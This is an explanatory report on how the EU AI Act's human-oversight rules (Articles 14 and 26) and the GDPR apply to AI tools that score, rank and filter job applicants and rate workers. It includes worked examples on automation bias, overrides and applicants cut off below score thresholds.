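# Human oversight of AI recommendations in hiring and worker evaluation under the EU AI Act

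## How AI recommendations reach recruiters and managers

Employers in Europe use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, score CVs, run first interviews and rate their current workers. Usually the software only makes a recommendation, which a recruiter, HR officer or manager (the reviewer) then accepts or rejects. In this report, a recommendation is any output that a person is meant to use in a decision about an applicant or worker, such as a score, rank, label, summary or yes-or-no answer.

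The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, classifies most tools for recruitment and worker evaluation as high-risk, which brings extra duties. One of these is human oversight, which means that people must be able to understand and monitor the system, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Some duties fall on the provider, who develops the system and places it on the market under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, here usually the employer or recruitment agency that uses it. For these systems the duties apply from 2 December 2027. How much a reviewer can do with these powers depends on what the reviewer is shown, which is determined by several earlier steps.

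### One application, from advert to decision

The AI tools that job applicants encounter are fairly well documented. *Aanwerving en selectie in het tijdperk van AI* ("Recruitment and selection in the age of AI"), a study by Wuidar, Engels and colleagues for Belgium's Institute for the Equality of Women and Men, draws on interviews with 14 recruiters and HR managers and eight software developers. It maps the tools they named onto six phases, from the first briefing to the contract. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) covers similar material from the research literature.

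Before Ana hears of the job, the payroll manager briefs a recruiter. Some of the Belgian recruiters let software take notes at this meeting, then have ChatGPT turn the notes into a standard report. Chatbots also draft the advert, the interview questions and a scorecard with the criteria for the post. The recruiter edits the drafts and publishes the advert. This is mostly clerical help, but an unintended criterion in these drafts, such as five years' experience where the manager would have settled for two, can end up in the screening software as a requirement.

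Recruiters usually search for candidates as well as receiving applications. LinkedIn Recruiter, which Wuidar and colleagues describe as close to the standard tool, suggests candidates based on their skills, profile or location. ETION's *AI en productiviteit* (2026), a Belgian business publication, describes a company that uses a module to search LinkedIn and propose CVs. The module adapts its next proposals to the recruiters' reactions, so a recruiter who keeps skipping people with career gaps may be shown fewer of them.

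Ana applies through the company's website. Her CV goes into an applicant tracking system, a database that employers use to collect and sort applications. A parser reads the file and copies her education, employers, dates and skills into separate fields. If it enters the wrong dates for her last job and creates a false gap in her employment history, every later step uses that error, and a recruiter who looks only at the fields has no reason to suspect it.

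The system then compares the fields with the vacancy and computes a match score, often a percentage. What the score measures varies widely between products. At the company in ETION, it depends only on terminology, and the company treats it as indicative. Such a system could score Ana, who wrote "salary administration" where the advert has "payroll", below an equally good clerk who copied the advert's word. Other systems learn from past matches which CVs to favour. One developer told Wuidar and colleagues that the firm had refused to build such a model; in that project, people do the matching. The developer argued that even without names and gender in the training data, the model might separate women's CVs from men's by writing style or layout.

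The system then ranks applicants by score, and the employer may set a cut-off. Fixed requirements have the same effect as a cut-off. Fabris and colleagues mention questionnaires that filter out applicants without a driving licence, for example. Ana scores 58% and the cut-off is 65%, so she does not appear on the list the recruiter opens. If there are more applications than the recruiter can read, quite possibly no one will ever look at hers.

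Automation can also move applicants forward. An in-house recruiter in banking and insurance told Wuidar and colleagues about a CV reader that sends applicants straight to the tests if the match is certain enough. At that stage, the recruiter said, "it is not the recruiter who decides", and saw this as more objective because nobody can be put off by a foreign name. These recommendations therefore take effect before any reviewer has seen them.

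If Ana had scored 71% instead, the recruiter would see her name and score, then advance or reject her, with or without opening her CV. Most people who speak of a "human in the loop" have this moment in mind.

The interview may involve AI too. HireVue, a product that came up in the Belgian interviews, films candidates while they answer set questions and produces a first analysis for the recruiter. According to Fabris and colleagues, models of this type infer personality and suitability from facial expressions, sentence length or tone of voice. In newer products, the software conducts the interview itself. EURES's *Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring* (2026), an article from the EU's network of employment services, retells a Vienna jobseeker's Instagram post about a system that kept interrupting, mistook short pauses for the end of an answer, would not go back to an earlier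 question and made errors in the transcript. This is one person's complaint, so it does not show how common such failures are. But a reviewer who had only that transcript would be judging the candidate on answers that were cut short or wrongly transcribed.

In the final phase, the payroll manager chooses among a few finalists and HR draws up the contract. None of the interviewees in Belgium mentioned an AI system for this phase. The manager may never have seen a match score and may not know that the shortlist was based on one.

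### From work data to an appraisal

The process is shorter for people already in the job. The employer collects data on their work, such as hours, tasks completed, customer ratings and sometimes location or computer activity. Software turns the data into a score, a ranking of colleagues or a flag such as "at risk of leaving". A manager uses this in an appraisal, which may lead to training, different shifts, a bonus, promotion or dismissal. The Council of Europe's *Key AI use cases* lists the tracking and analysis of employee performance among the current uses of AI at work.

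A manager reviewing a call-centre worker's low score for calls handled per hour may know that the worker gets the difficult customers, and can discount the score. A recruiter reading a stranger's CV lacks this kind of knowledge. But the manager also has a history with the worker, and Fabris and colleagues cite research in which personal relationships and stereotypes about competence distort supervisors' ratings.

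These ratings can also affect later hiring. Fabris and colleagues point out that employers use data on staff turnover to improve their hiring systems, which learn to predict how long new applicants will stay. A manager who dismisses someone after a poor score therefore adds to the data on which kinds of applicant do not stay. Fabris and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 300 HR leaders in US companies, 98% of whom said that software and algorithms would assist them with layoff decisions that year, though "software" might include tools as simple as a spreadsheet.

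Most of the European evidence comes from workers. The European Commission (2025) reported a survey by its Joint Research Centre of more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states, in which 37% said that their employer used AI and other tools to monitor working hours. The question does not separate AI from other tools, and monitoring hours is much more limited than rating performance. The Commission adds that the automatic allocation or evaluation of work is becoming more common.

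### The forms a recommendation takes

A reviewer who gets a score must still decide whether, for example, 71% is good, and the percentage suggests more precision than a count of matching words can support. A rank is harder to interpret because it shows the order of applicants but not the distances between them. The fifth and sixth applicants may be practically equal, even though only five get an interview. A rank also depends on who else applied. Yes/no advice ("invite", "do not invite") already includes the cut-off, so a reviewer who wants to disagree has to reconsider a decision that seems already made.

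Written summaries have spread with chatbots. A summary of a candidate's CV contains no verdict, but it leaves things out, and a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot notice what is missing. The same is true of the transcript of an AI-led interview. A rating of that interview adds a score, which errors in the transcript can affect.

Wuidar and colleagues borrow a scale that classifies systems by whether they search and analyse information, predict, recommend, generate content or act by themselves within a set frame. Only systems at the "recommend" level formally give recommendations, but the levels overlap in a recruiter's daily work. A predicted match of 58% is not advice, yet it steers the recruiter as surely as "do not invite" would. The researchers also found recruiters who, on their own initiative, use general tools that are not designed for recruitment and are not part of the employer's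 official systems.

### How many employers use such tools

Recent surveys count slightly different things, so a single figure for Europe would mislead. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20.0% of businesses used AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The figures cover businesses with ten or more employees, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Most of that use is for tasks such as text analysis and image generation, so the share that uses AI in hiring must be much smaller.

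For *AI-Barometer*, Standaert, Lecocq and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of Flemish firms with at least five employees between June and September 2025 and weighted the 2,915 usable responses by sector and size. They found that 58.8% of firms used at least one AI technology. Of those, 17.3% (about 10% of all firms) used it for staff policy or recruitment, a category that includes profiling employees, analysing their performance and automating recruitment. Among AI users, the share was 15.4% in firms with five to nine employees, 25.4% in those with 250 or more, and 42.1% in hotels and restaurants. They expect their overall adoption rate to be higher than Eurostat's because they questioned people responsible for technology and did so later in the year.

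Recruiters themselves report far more AI use. In a survey that Wuidar and colleagues ran from May to August 2025, 74% of 416 recruitment professionals used AI in at least one phase of hiring. By phase, the figures were 77% for preparation, such as writing adverts, 43% for finding candidates and 21% for selection. These are evidently percentages of a smaller group, since 77% is more than 74%. If that group is the recruiters who use AI at all, about 16% of the whole sample used it in selection. The sample was not random, because the questionnaire went out through professional associations, LinkedIn and the trade press, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to fill it in.

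The two Belgian surveys are more consistent than their headline figures suggest. One covers firms, most of them small, and the other covers people whose job is hiring, many of them in large organisations. In both, only a minority used tools that score or filter applicants in 2025, while using chatbots to write job adverts was much more common. EURES reports that 39% of businesses worldwide used AI in HR by the end of 2025, but this figure deserves little weight because EURES does not give its source or method.

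### Following, overriding and being right

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation. For example, a recruiter overrides the system by interviewing an applicant it placed below the cutoff, or by rejecting the applicant it ranked first. The adherence rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers follow.

Reviewers can rely on AI recommendations too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. A recruiter shows it if he reads in Ana's CV that she ran a payroll for six years, sees 58% next to her name and concludes that something must be wrong with her. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. A recruiter shows it if he ignores a well-tested skills score after one bad hire and goes back to gut feeling,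 which has also led to many bad hires.

Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without an assessment that could have led to a different decision. A recruiter who ticks "reject" for forty applicants in two minutes, without opening a CV, is rubber-stamping, even if all forty rejections are correct. A recruiter with automation bias, by contrast, may read every CV carefully and still give the score too much weight.

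Whether following is good or bad depends on whether the system was right, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Correct decision | The reviewer adds an error: a strong applicant with a high score gets a rejection |
| **System wrong** | The error passes through: Ana stays rejected | The reviewer removes the error: Ana gets an interview |

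Ana's case in the bottom row is a wrong rejection: the system scores a suitable applicant too low for consideration.

The table implies that the adherence rate alone is not enough to tell whether a reviewer improves on a system's recommendations. Suppose a system gives yes/no advice on 100 applicants and is right about 80 of them. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation makes 80 correct decisions. A second reviewer overrides 14 recommendations, correcting 10 of the 20 wrong ones and reversing 4 of the 80 right ones, and makes 86 correct decisions. A third also overrides 14, but corrects only 2 wrong ones and reverses 12 right ones, and makes 70 correct decisions. The second and third reviewers both have an adherence rate of 86%, but the second did better than the system alone and the third did considerably worse.

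If the system is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer overrides a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and a share *r* of its right ones, the share of correct final decisions is *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *ar*. Review increases accuracy only when *c*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), a threshold that rises as the system becomes more accurate. The reviewer must be more than 4 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one if the system is right 80% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95% of the time.

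This sum counts all errors equally, although a wrong rejection may deprive Ana of a job while a wrong invitation wastes an hour of the company's time. Errors can also fall mostly on one group. Lashkari and Cheng (2023), in *Finding the Magic Sauce*, recall that Amazon found in 2015 that its tool for matching candidates to jobs favoured men. If a reviewer of such a tool corrected wrong rejections of men more often than those of women, the number of correct decisions would rise, but the gap between the sexes would widen. Employers also can't easily fill in the table, because rejected applicants have no chance to show that the rejection was a mistake.

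Recruiters tend to be confident in their ability to check AI recommendations. A freelance recruiter told Wuidar and colleagues that AI is like a good intern, useful for many things, whose work you must always check. The AI Act's oversight requirements rest on a similar hope that human reviewers will catch the system's errors. In practice, reviewers may remove those errors, pass them on, or add new ones.

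## What Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to the software that gave Ana 58% only if that software is high-risk. If it is, the provider has to build it so that people can oversee it (Article 14), and the employer has to assign suitable people to oversee it (Article 26). In July 2026 an EU regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

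### Which tools count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and point 4 covers employment. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems for making decisions on working conditions, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), recruitment is listed because it is the main way into the labour market and because employers know far more than applicants about the job and the competition.

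Whether a tool is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Putting a person between the tool and the decision does not change that purpose. *Employment*, a European Commission help page on the Act, gives the example of a tool much like the one that scored Ana. It compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or a "top 5 candidates" list, which recruiters can override. The Commission still considers it high-risk because recruiters use the scores as a primary input. Under the draft guidelines, it is enough that a tool appreciably influences the hiring decision, for example by drawing up a shortlist.

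Classification by intended purpose works less well for general chatbots, whose providers may never have intended them for hiring. Some recruiters in the Belgian interviews used such tools on their own initiative. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. It is debatable whether a recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank ten CVs has done that.

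### When a tool escapes under Article 6(3)

A provider can take a tool out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. Under Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, one of four conditions has to apply. In each case the tool does no more than the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking a lawyer's membership number against the bar association's register.
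- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of an assessment that a recruiter has written.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories.

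Whether software is exempt depends partly on when the human does the work. Suppose a recruiter reads Ana's CV, decides to invite her and writes a short justification. Software that tidies up the justification can be exempt, but software that reassesses the CV and proposes a rejection cannot, because the draft guidelines rule out any "improvement" that produces a materially different result. A program that just flags the invitation as unusual for this recruiter might be exempt, but only if someone then properly reviews the case, considering both the flag and what the recruiter had considered.

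The European Commission expressly states that providers cannot obtain an exemption just by requiring a human to look at the output. A tool also does not count as preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. Calling a match score "indicative", as the company described by ETION does, would therefore probably not qualify a tool for an exemption.

The exception doesn't cover most scoring tools anyway, because they profile people. A tool on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it does this, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. It is hard to see how software could score Ana's suitability as a payroll clerk without profiling her. The rule also applies when a tool profiles recruiters. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistencies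 in hiring decisions remains high-risk because it evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them.

The parser that misread the dates of Ana's last job is a less obvious case. The Commission lists software that organises CV information in a searchable database as exempt, but the draft guidelines treat several components as one system when together they materially influence a decision. A parser that feeds a match score is then part of a high-risk system, and the provider has to deal with its mistakes.

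Providers judge for themselves whether the exception applies. They must document this assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the documentation to the authorities on request. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exception could be narrower than many providers expect.

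The Commission applies the same approach to existing workers. Scheduling software that gives the best shifts to the workers with the highest ratings is high-risk. So is a ride-hailing system that adjusts drivers' pay by their ratings. The company formally has human oversight, but the system is still high-risk because in practice the algorithm sets the pay and appeals rarely change it. Software that marks quizzes in a voluntary training course and shows the feedback only to the employee falls outside point 4(b).

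### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs.

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A screen that shows a candidate's score and an approve button, but gives no access to the CV, would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The paragraph does not define effective oversight or set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

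Under **paragraph 2**, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. This includes risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers uses that depart from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour. A provider that tells recruiters to read every CV can't rely on that instruction alone, because it can foresee that some will read only the scores.

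**Paragraph 3** requires the oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. In a CV-ranking tool, a built-in measure might be a button that shows the applicants below the cut-off, and a measure for the employer might be an instruction to read a sample of rejected CVs each week. The provider has a good deal of choice, and measures left to the employer cost the provider less.

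**Paragraph 4** contains the five abilities that the provider must make possible for the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate". They are as follows:

- **Understanding and monitoring (a).** Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and to notice anomalies. Ana's recruiter would need to know that the tool compares vocabulary, and that it may miss a payroll clerk who wrote "salary administration".
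- **Awareness of automation bias (b).** Reviewers must be able to remain aware that they may rely on the output too much. The clause mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which describes most hiring tools.
- **Interpretation (c).** Reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly. For Ana, this means knowing whether 58% is a share of matched terms, a predicted chance of success or her position among the other applicants.
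- **Disregarding and overriding (d).** In any particular situation, reviewers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter can invite Ana in spite of the score.
- **Intervening and stopping (e).** Reviewers must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. The drafters probably had machines in mind. For a ranking tool it could mean suspending automatic rejections and keeping the applications for someone to read.

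The paragraph lists five abilities but does not require the recruiter to use any of them on a given application, or to open Ana's CV.

**Paragraph 5** sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum purposes if it would be disproportionate. The rule doesn't cover ordinary recruitment, so one reviewer can be enough for a CV-ranking tool.

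### What the employer has to do under Article 26

Article 26(2), as worded in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Without competence in payroll work, Ana's recruiter may not recognise her experience if it is described in different terms. Without training, he may mistake 58% for the probability that she can do the job. If the head of HR has to approve every departure from the ranking, the recruiter lacks authority. Support presumably includes time, though the article does not mention it. The Act does not specify any qualification, number of training hours or maximum caseload.

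The Omnibus has weakened a related duty. Previously, providers and deployers of all AI systems had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to support its development, because, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a strict obligation did not suit every company and weighed particularly on smaller ones. This change does not excuse employers from the separate duty to have trained people oversee high-risk systems.

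Article 26(1) requires employers to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, so their duties depend on what the provider has written. An employer who never reads rejected CVs risks breaching this duty if the instructions recommend reading a sample, but the duty is much harder to enforce if the instructions only advise recruiters to "use their judgement". Under Article 26(3), employers remain free to organise their own staff and resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

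Employers must also monitor the system. If an employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the tool. It must report serious incidents immediately. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as injuries and damage, so a ranking tool that unlawfully discriminates against women could cause one.

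The table divides these duties between the software company that sells the CV-ranking tool and the employer that Ana applied to.

| Matter | Software company (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | Makes it possible to interpret the score and understand its limits | Chooses and trains recruiters who can do so |
| Overriding | Builds in ways to disregard or reverse the ranking | Gives recruiters the authority to use them |
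| Oversight measures | Builds them in, or identifies them for the employer | Carries out those left to it and organises the work |
| Automation bias | Enables recruiters to remain aware of it | Has no separate duty, only those on training and support |
| Data | Meets the Act's requirements for training and test data | Ensures relevant and representative input data, as far as it controls them |
| Faults | Designs the tool so that reviewers can detect anomalies | Monitors, reports risks and suspends use |
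| Information | Supplies instructions for use | Tells applicants that it uses the tool |

An employer that develops its own ranking tool and puts it into service under its own name has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. If the tool affects existing staff, the employer must also inform the workers and their representatives before using it. National law and collective agreements may go further, because under Article 2(11) member states can keep or introduce rules that protect workers better.

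### The automation bias clause

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables reviewers to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on it. It does not require the provider to prevent over-reliance, and the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier have examined how little this provision requires. On this reading, a provider could display "Scores may be wrong, use your own judgement" above the ranking and claim to have complied, even if recruiters went on to approve every score.

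Awareness is also difficult to enforce. An inspector can check that the warning is on the screen, but not whether a recruiter still has it in mind on the eightieth application. Even a recruiter who remembers it may not decide differently. The duty falls on the provider, which designs the screen but has less influence over the recruiter's working day than the employer does. The employer determines how many applications the recruiter handles in an hour and how managers react when the recruiter departs from the ranking.

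The clause has no counterpart for algorithm aversion. The closest the paragraph comes to that is the ability to interpret the output correctly.

Other provisions make up for some of this. Article 14(1) requires a design that people can oversee effectively, and Article 26(2) requires that overseers have authority and support. Together, these might allow a regulator to object to a tool that lets users accept a score with one click but makes them fill in a two-page form to override it. A direct duty to prevent automation bias would have problems too, because no one can tell from a single accepted recommendation whether the recruiter was biased or simply agreed.

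Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi view Article 14 more favourably and treat human oversight as a route to fairness. The text offers some support for this, since the fundamental rights in paragraph 2 include protection against discrimination. A reviewer can also notice unfairness that an overall accuracy figure does not show. For example, if a tool gives low scores to people who trained abroad because it does not recognise their diplomas, a recruiter who understands the diplomas can correct each score and report the fault.

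The Omnibus now allows employers that use high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias, though only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. An employer could use such data to check whether its recruiters and the tool together disadvantage a group.

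A recruiter who understands automation bias may still prefer applicants with familiar surnames. Article 14 covers how recruiters oversee the AI system and has no rule about their own prejudices, which fall under equal treatment law.

### Does the Act forbid hiring decisions without a human?

The common claim that the AI Act bars employers from letting software make the final hiring decision is wrong, or at least goes well beyond the Act's text. For example, *EU AI Act and Recruitment AI in Germany*, a marketing page on compound-website.pages.dev, states that "pure automation violates both the AI Act and GDPR Article 22".

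Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a person to take or confirm each decision about an applicant. Legislators wrote rules of this kind for certain biometric systems but not for employment. Article 14(5) forbids action on a remote biometric identification until two people have confirmed it, and Article 26(10) forbids law enforcement authorities to take decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of certain biometric systems. Article 26(11) also requires deployers to inform people about high-risk systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions", so the drafters evidently expected some of these systems to make decisions.

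An employer must still have such a system overseen by competent people who can stop it and reverse its output in any particular situation. But the Act's wording would allow them to monitor the system as a whole, by checking samples and rejection figures, while the software rejected applicants who scored below 65% without anyone reading their CVs.

The main obstacle to fully automated decisions in hiring and worker evaluation is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which the AI Act leaves intact. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals mention online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law,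 or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The exception for contracts can apply in hiring. In guidance from 2018, the European data protection authorities described an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post, who may need fully automated means to sift out irrelevant ones. Under the same guidance, a decision falls outside Article 22 only if the human involvement is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. A recruiter who rubber-stamps forty rejections would probably not meet this standard. The claim about "pure automation" is therefore much closer to the truth for the GDPR, although the rule has exceptions.

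In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 of the GDPR to some scores that a human decision-maker uses. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave lenders scores estimating the probability that a person would repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, applicants could be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender would not have one and the agency would not have to give one. An outside company that scores Ana for an employer is in a closely similar position, since a job application also concerns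 a contract and the recruiter may draw strongly on the score. But the case was about credit, and the Court did not say how much weight counts as "strongly". An employer can't show that a recruiter did not draw strongly on a score just by pointing to the recruiter's formal right to override it.

### The calendar, the guidelines and the missing standard

The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported. Some press reports in August 2026 still gave the old date, as does the marketing page with the claim about pure automation. The new date is in Article 113 of the amended Act, and regulators have begun to publish it, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS does in its set of answers, *Digital omnibus on artificial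 intelligence*.

Some tools already on the market may be exempt for longer. Under the grace period in Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarified the scope of this exception, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. Hiring software changes often, so the exception may not last long for any one product, but providers and authorities could well disagree over which updates are significant.

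The GDPR applies in the meantime. So does the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, even if a human oversees the system. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing guidelines on high-risk classification, partly because it needed more time to provide legal certainty, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. It published a draft in May and consulted on it until 23 July. In early September, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still presented the text as a draft. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy, gives the end of 2026 as the Commission's target for the final version. The examples above may therefore change,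 and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts. The guidelines also concern which systems are high-risk, so they do not explain how to design a good override function.

That kind of detail belongs in a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been working on a standard that includes human oversight, but their programme has run late. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council cited the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Until a standard on oversight is available, providers have to work out for themselves whether a line of warning text satisfies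 Article 14(4)(b) or whether they need to test how recruiters behave when the score is wrong.

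## Volume, ranking and the applicants nobody reviews

A recruiter can override a recommendation only for an applicant she sees. Ana scored 58% and the list shows only applicants who scored at least 65%, so even a recruiter with the training, authority and support that Article 26 requires could not correct Ana's score. In the formula for the value of review, *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that the recruiter overrides, is zero for wrongly rejected applicants she doesn't see.

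### How applicants drop off the list

The largest record of a score cut-off used in hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that tested job applicants with online games and sent employers its recommendations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 current employees played the games. The model scored every applicant between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications fell below that cut-off.

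The researchers did not observe how employers acted on the recommendations. They treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read. Recruiters look further down the ranking when there are fewer applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which applicants ranked in the bottom half made the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time.

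How many suitable applicants a filter removes depends heavily on how it works. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) compares two kinds of filter on the same 1,000 pairs of CVs and jobs. A keyword filter found 45% of the qualified candidates, while one that compared meanings found 92% and let through fewer unqualified ones. This was a simulation, so real products may do better or worse. But a keyword filter misses applicants like Ana, whose CV did not use the advert's words.

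Even without a score or cut-off, a list of applicants has to be in some order. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) describes HR officers at a large European company who sorted candidates by whatever fields their hiring platform offered, such as last name. Some officers went through the whole pool and others only part of it. The officers mainly wanted enough people who met the minimum requirements, and the order among those they selected did not necessarily matter to them. An officer who goes down an alphabetical list and stops once there are enough qualified people may never reach applicants whose names begin with M or later.

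### Why the top of the list gets most of the attention

People tend to choose items near the top of a list even when those further down are just as good. This position bias is difficult to measure because a good ranking puts the best items first, so clicks on the top results reflect quality as well as position. To separate the two, an online marketplace where customers look for professionals to hire randomised the order of its search results. According to *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022), the effect of position fell sharply over the first few results and then flattened out, though the tenth result, at the bottom of the first page, did slightly better than the ninth. The bias was large, but much smaller than the company had estimated from data without randomisation. These were customers choosing a service provider, and a recruiter paid to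 fill a post may well read further.

The bias can also reinforce itself. A tool that learns from recruiters' clicks, as the LinkedIn module in the ETION report does, may learn to favour the kinds of people it already placed near the top. A language model that ranks candidates can also have a position bias, according to *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), because the order in which it receives the CVs affects its choice.

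Alvarez and colleagues simulated how list order affects a shortlist of six from 120 candidates. When the order was unrelated to quality, a screener who stopped at the sixth acceptable candidate could miss the best one. When the list ran from best to worst, the same screener picked the best six, and even a moderate correlation between rank and quality came close to that result. They also modelled fatigue by making the screener's judgement less reliable with each candidate. Where strong candidates were rare, a tired screener who reviewed everyone sometimes chose worse candidates than one who stopped early.

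A ranking can therefore help a recruiter who won't read every application, if it reflects quality. The simulation met this condition by design because it ordered the list by candidates' true quality. Ana, by contrast, ranks low because of her vocabulary.

Rank also matters within the shortlist. If a list of 50 contains equal numbers of men and women but most of the women are in the bottom half, a check that only counts men and women would find nothing wrong, though the recruiter may barely look at the women. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites work arguing that fairness checks on rankings should consider exposure, the attention each position receives.

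### A worked example with 1,000 applicants

In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them from suitable people. Its tool forwards 50 applicants, of whom 35 are suitable. The tool has therefore wrongly forwarded 15 applicants and wrongly rejected 65. It is right about the other 920, an accuracy of 92%, although it has rejected nearly two thirds of the suitable applicants. A tool that rejected everybody would be 90% accurate.

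A recruiter then reviews the 50 without error. She removes the 15 wrong inclusions but finds none of the 65 wrong rejections, because she never sees those applications. Accuracy rises to 93.5%, and no amount of care, training or awareness of automation bias can raise it further with this list.

The table shows what she could find with more time, if she needs three minutes per application and always judges correctly.

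| What the recruiter reads | Applications | Hours | Suitable people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 applications at random, without the tool | 50 | 2.5 | About 5 |
| The tool's shortlist | 50 | 2.5 | 35 |
| The shortlist and a random 95 of the 950 rejected | 145 | 7.25 | 41 or 42 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |

Reading the sample of 95 takes 4.75 hours and should turn up six or seven suitable people, since 65 of the 950 rejected applicants are suitable. The other 58 or 59 stay rejected, so the sample rescues few people, though it can also help show how often the tool goes wrong. If the scores track suitability at all, she would probably find more suitable people by reading the 95 applications just below the cut-off. But then she would learn nothing about applicants near the bottom, where a tool that misreads foreign diplomas might have put suitable people.

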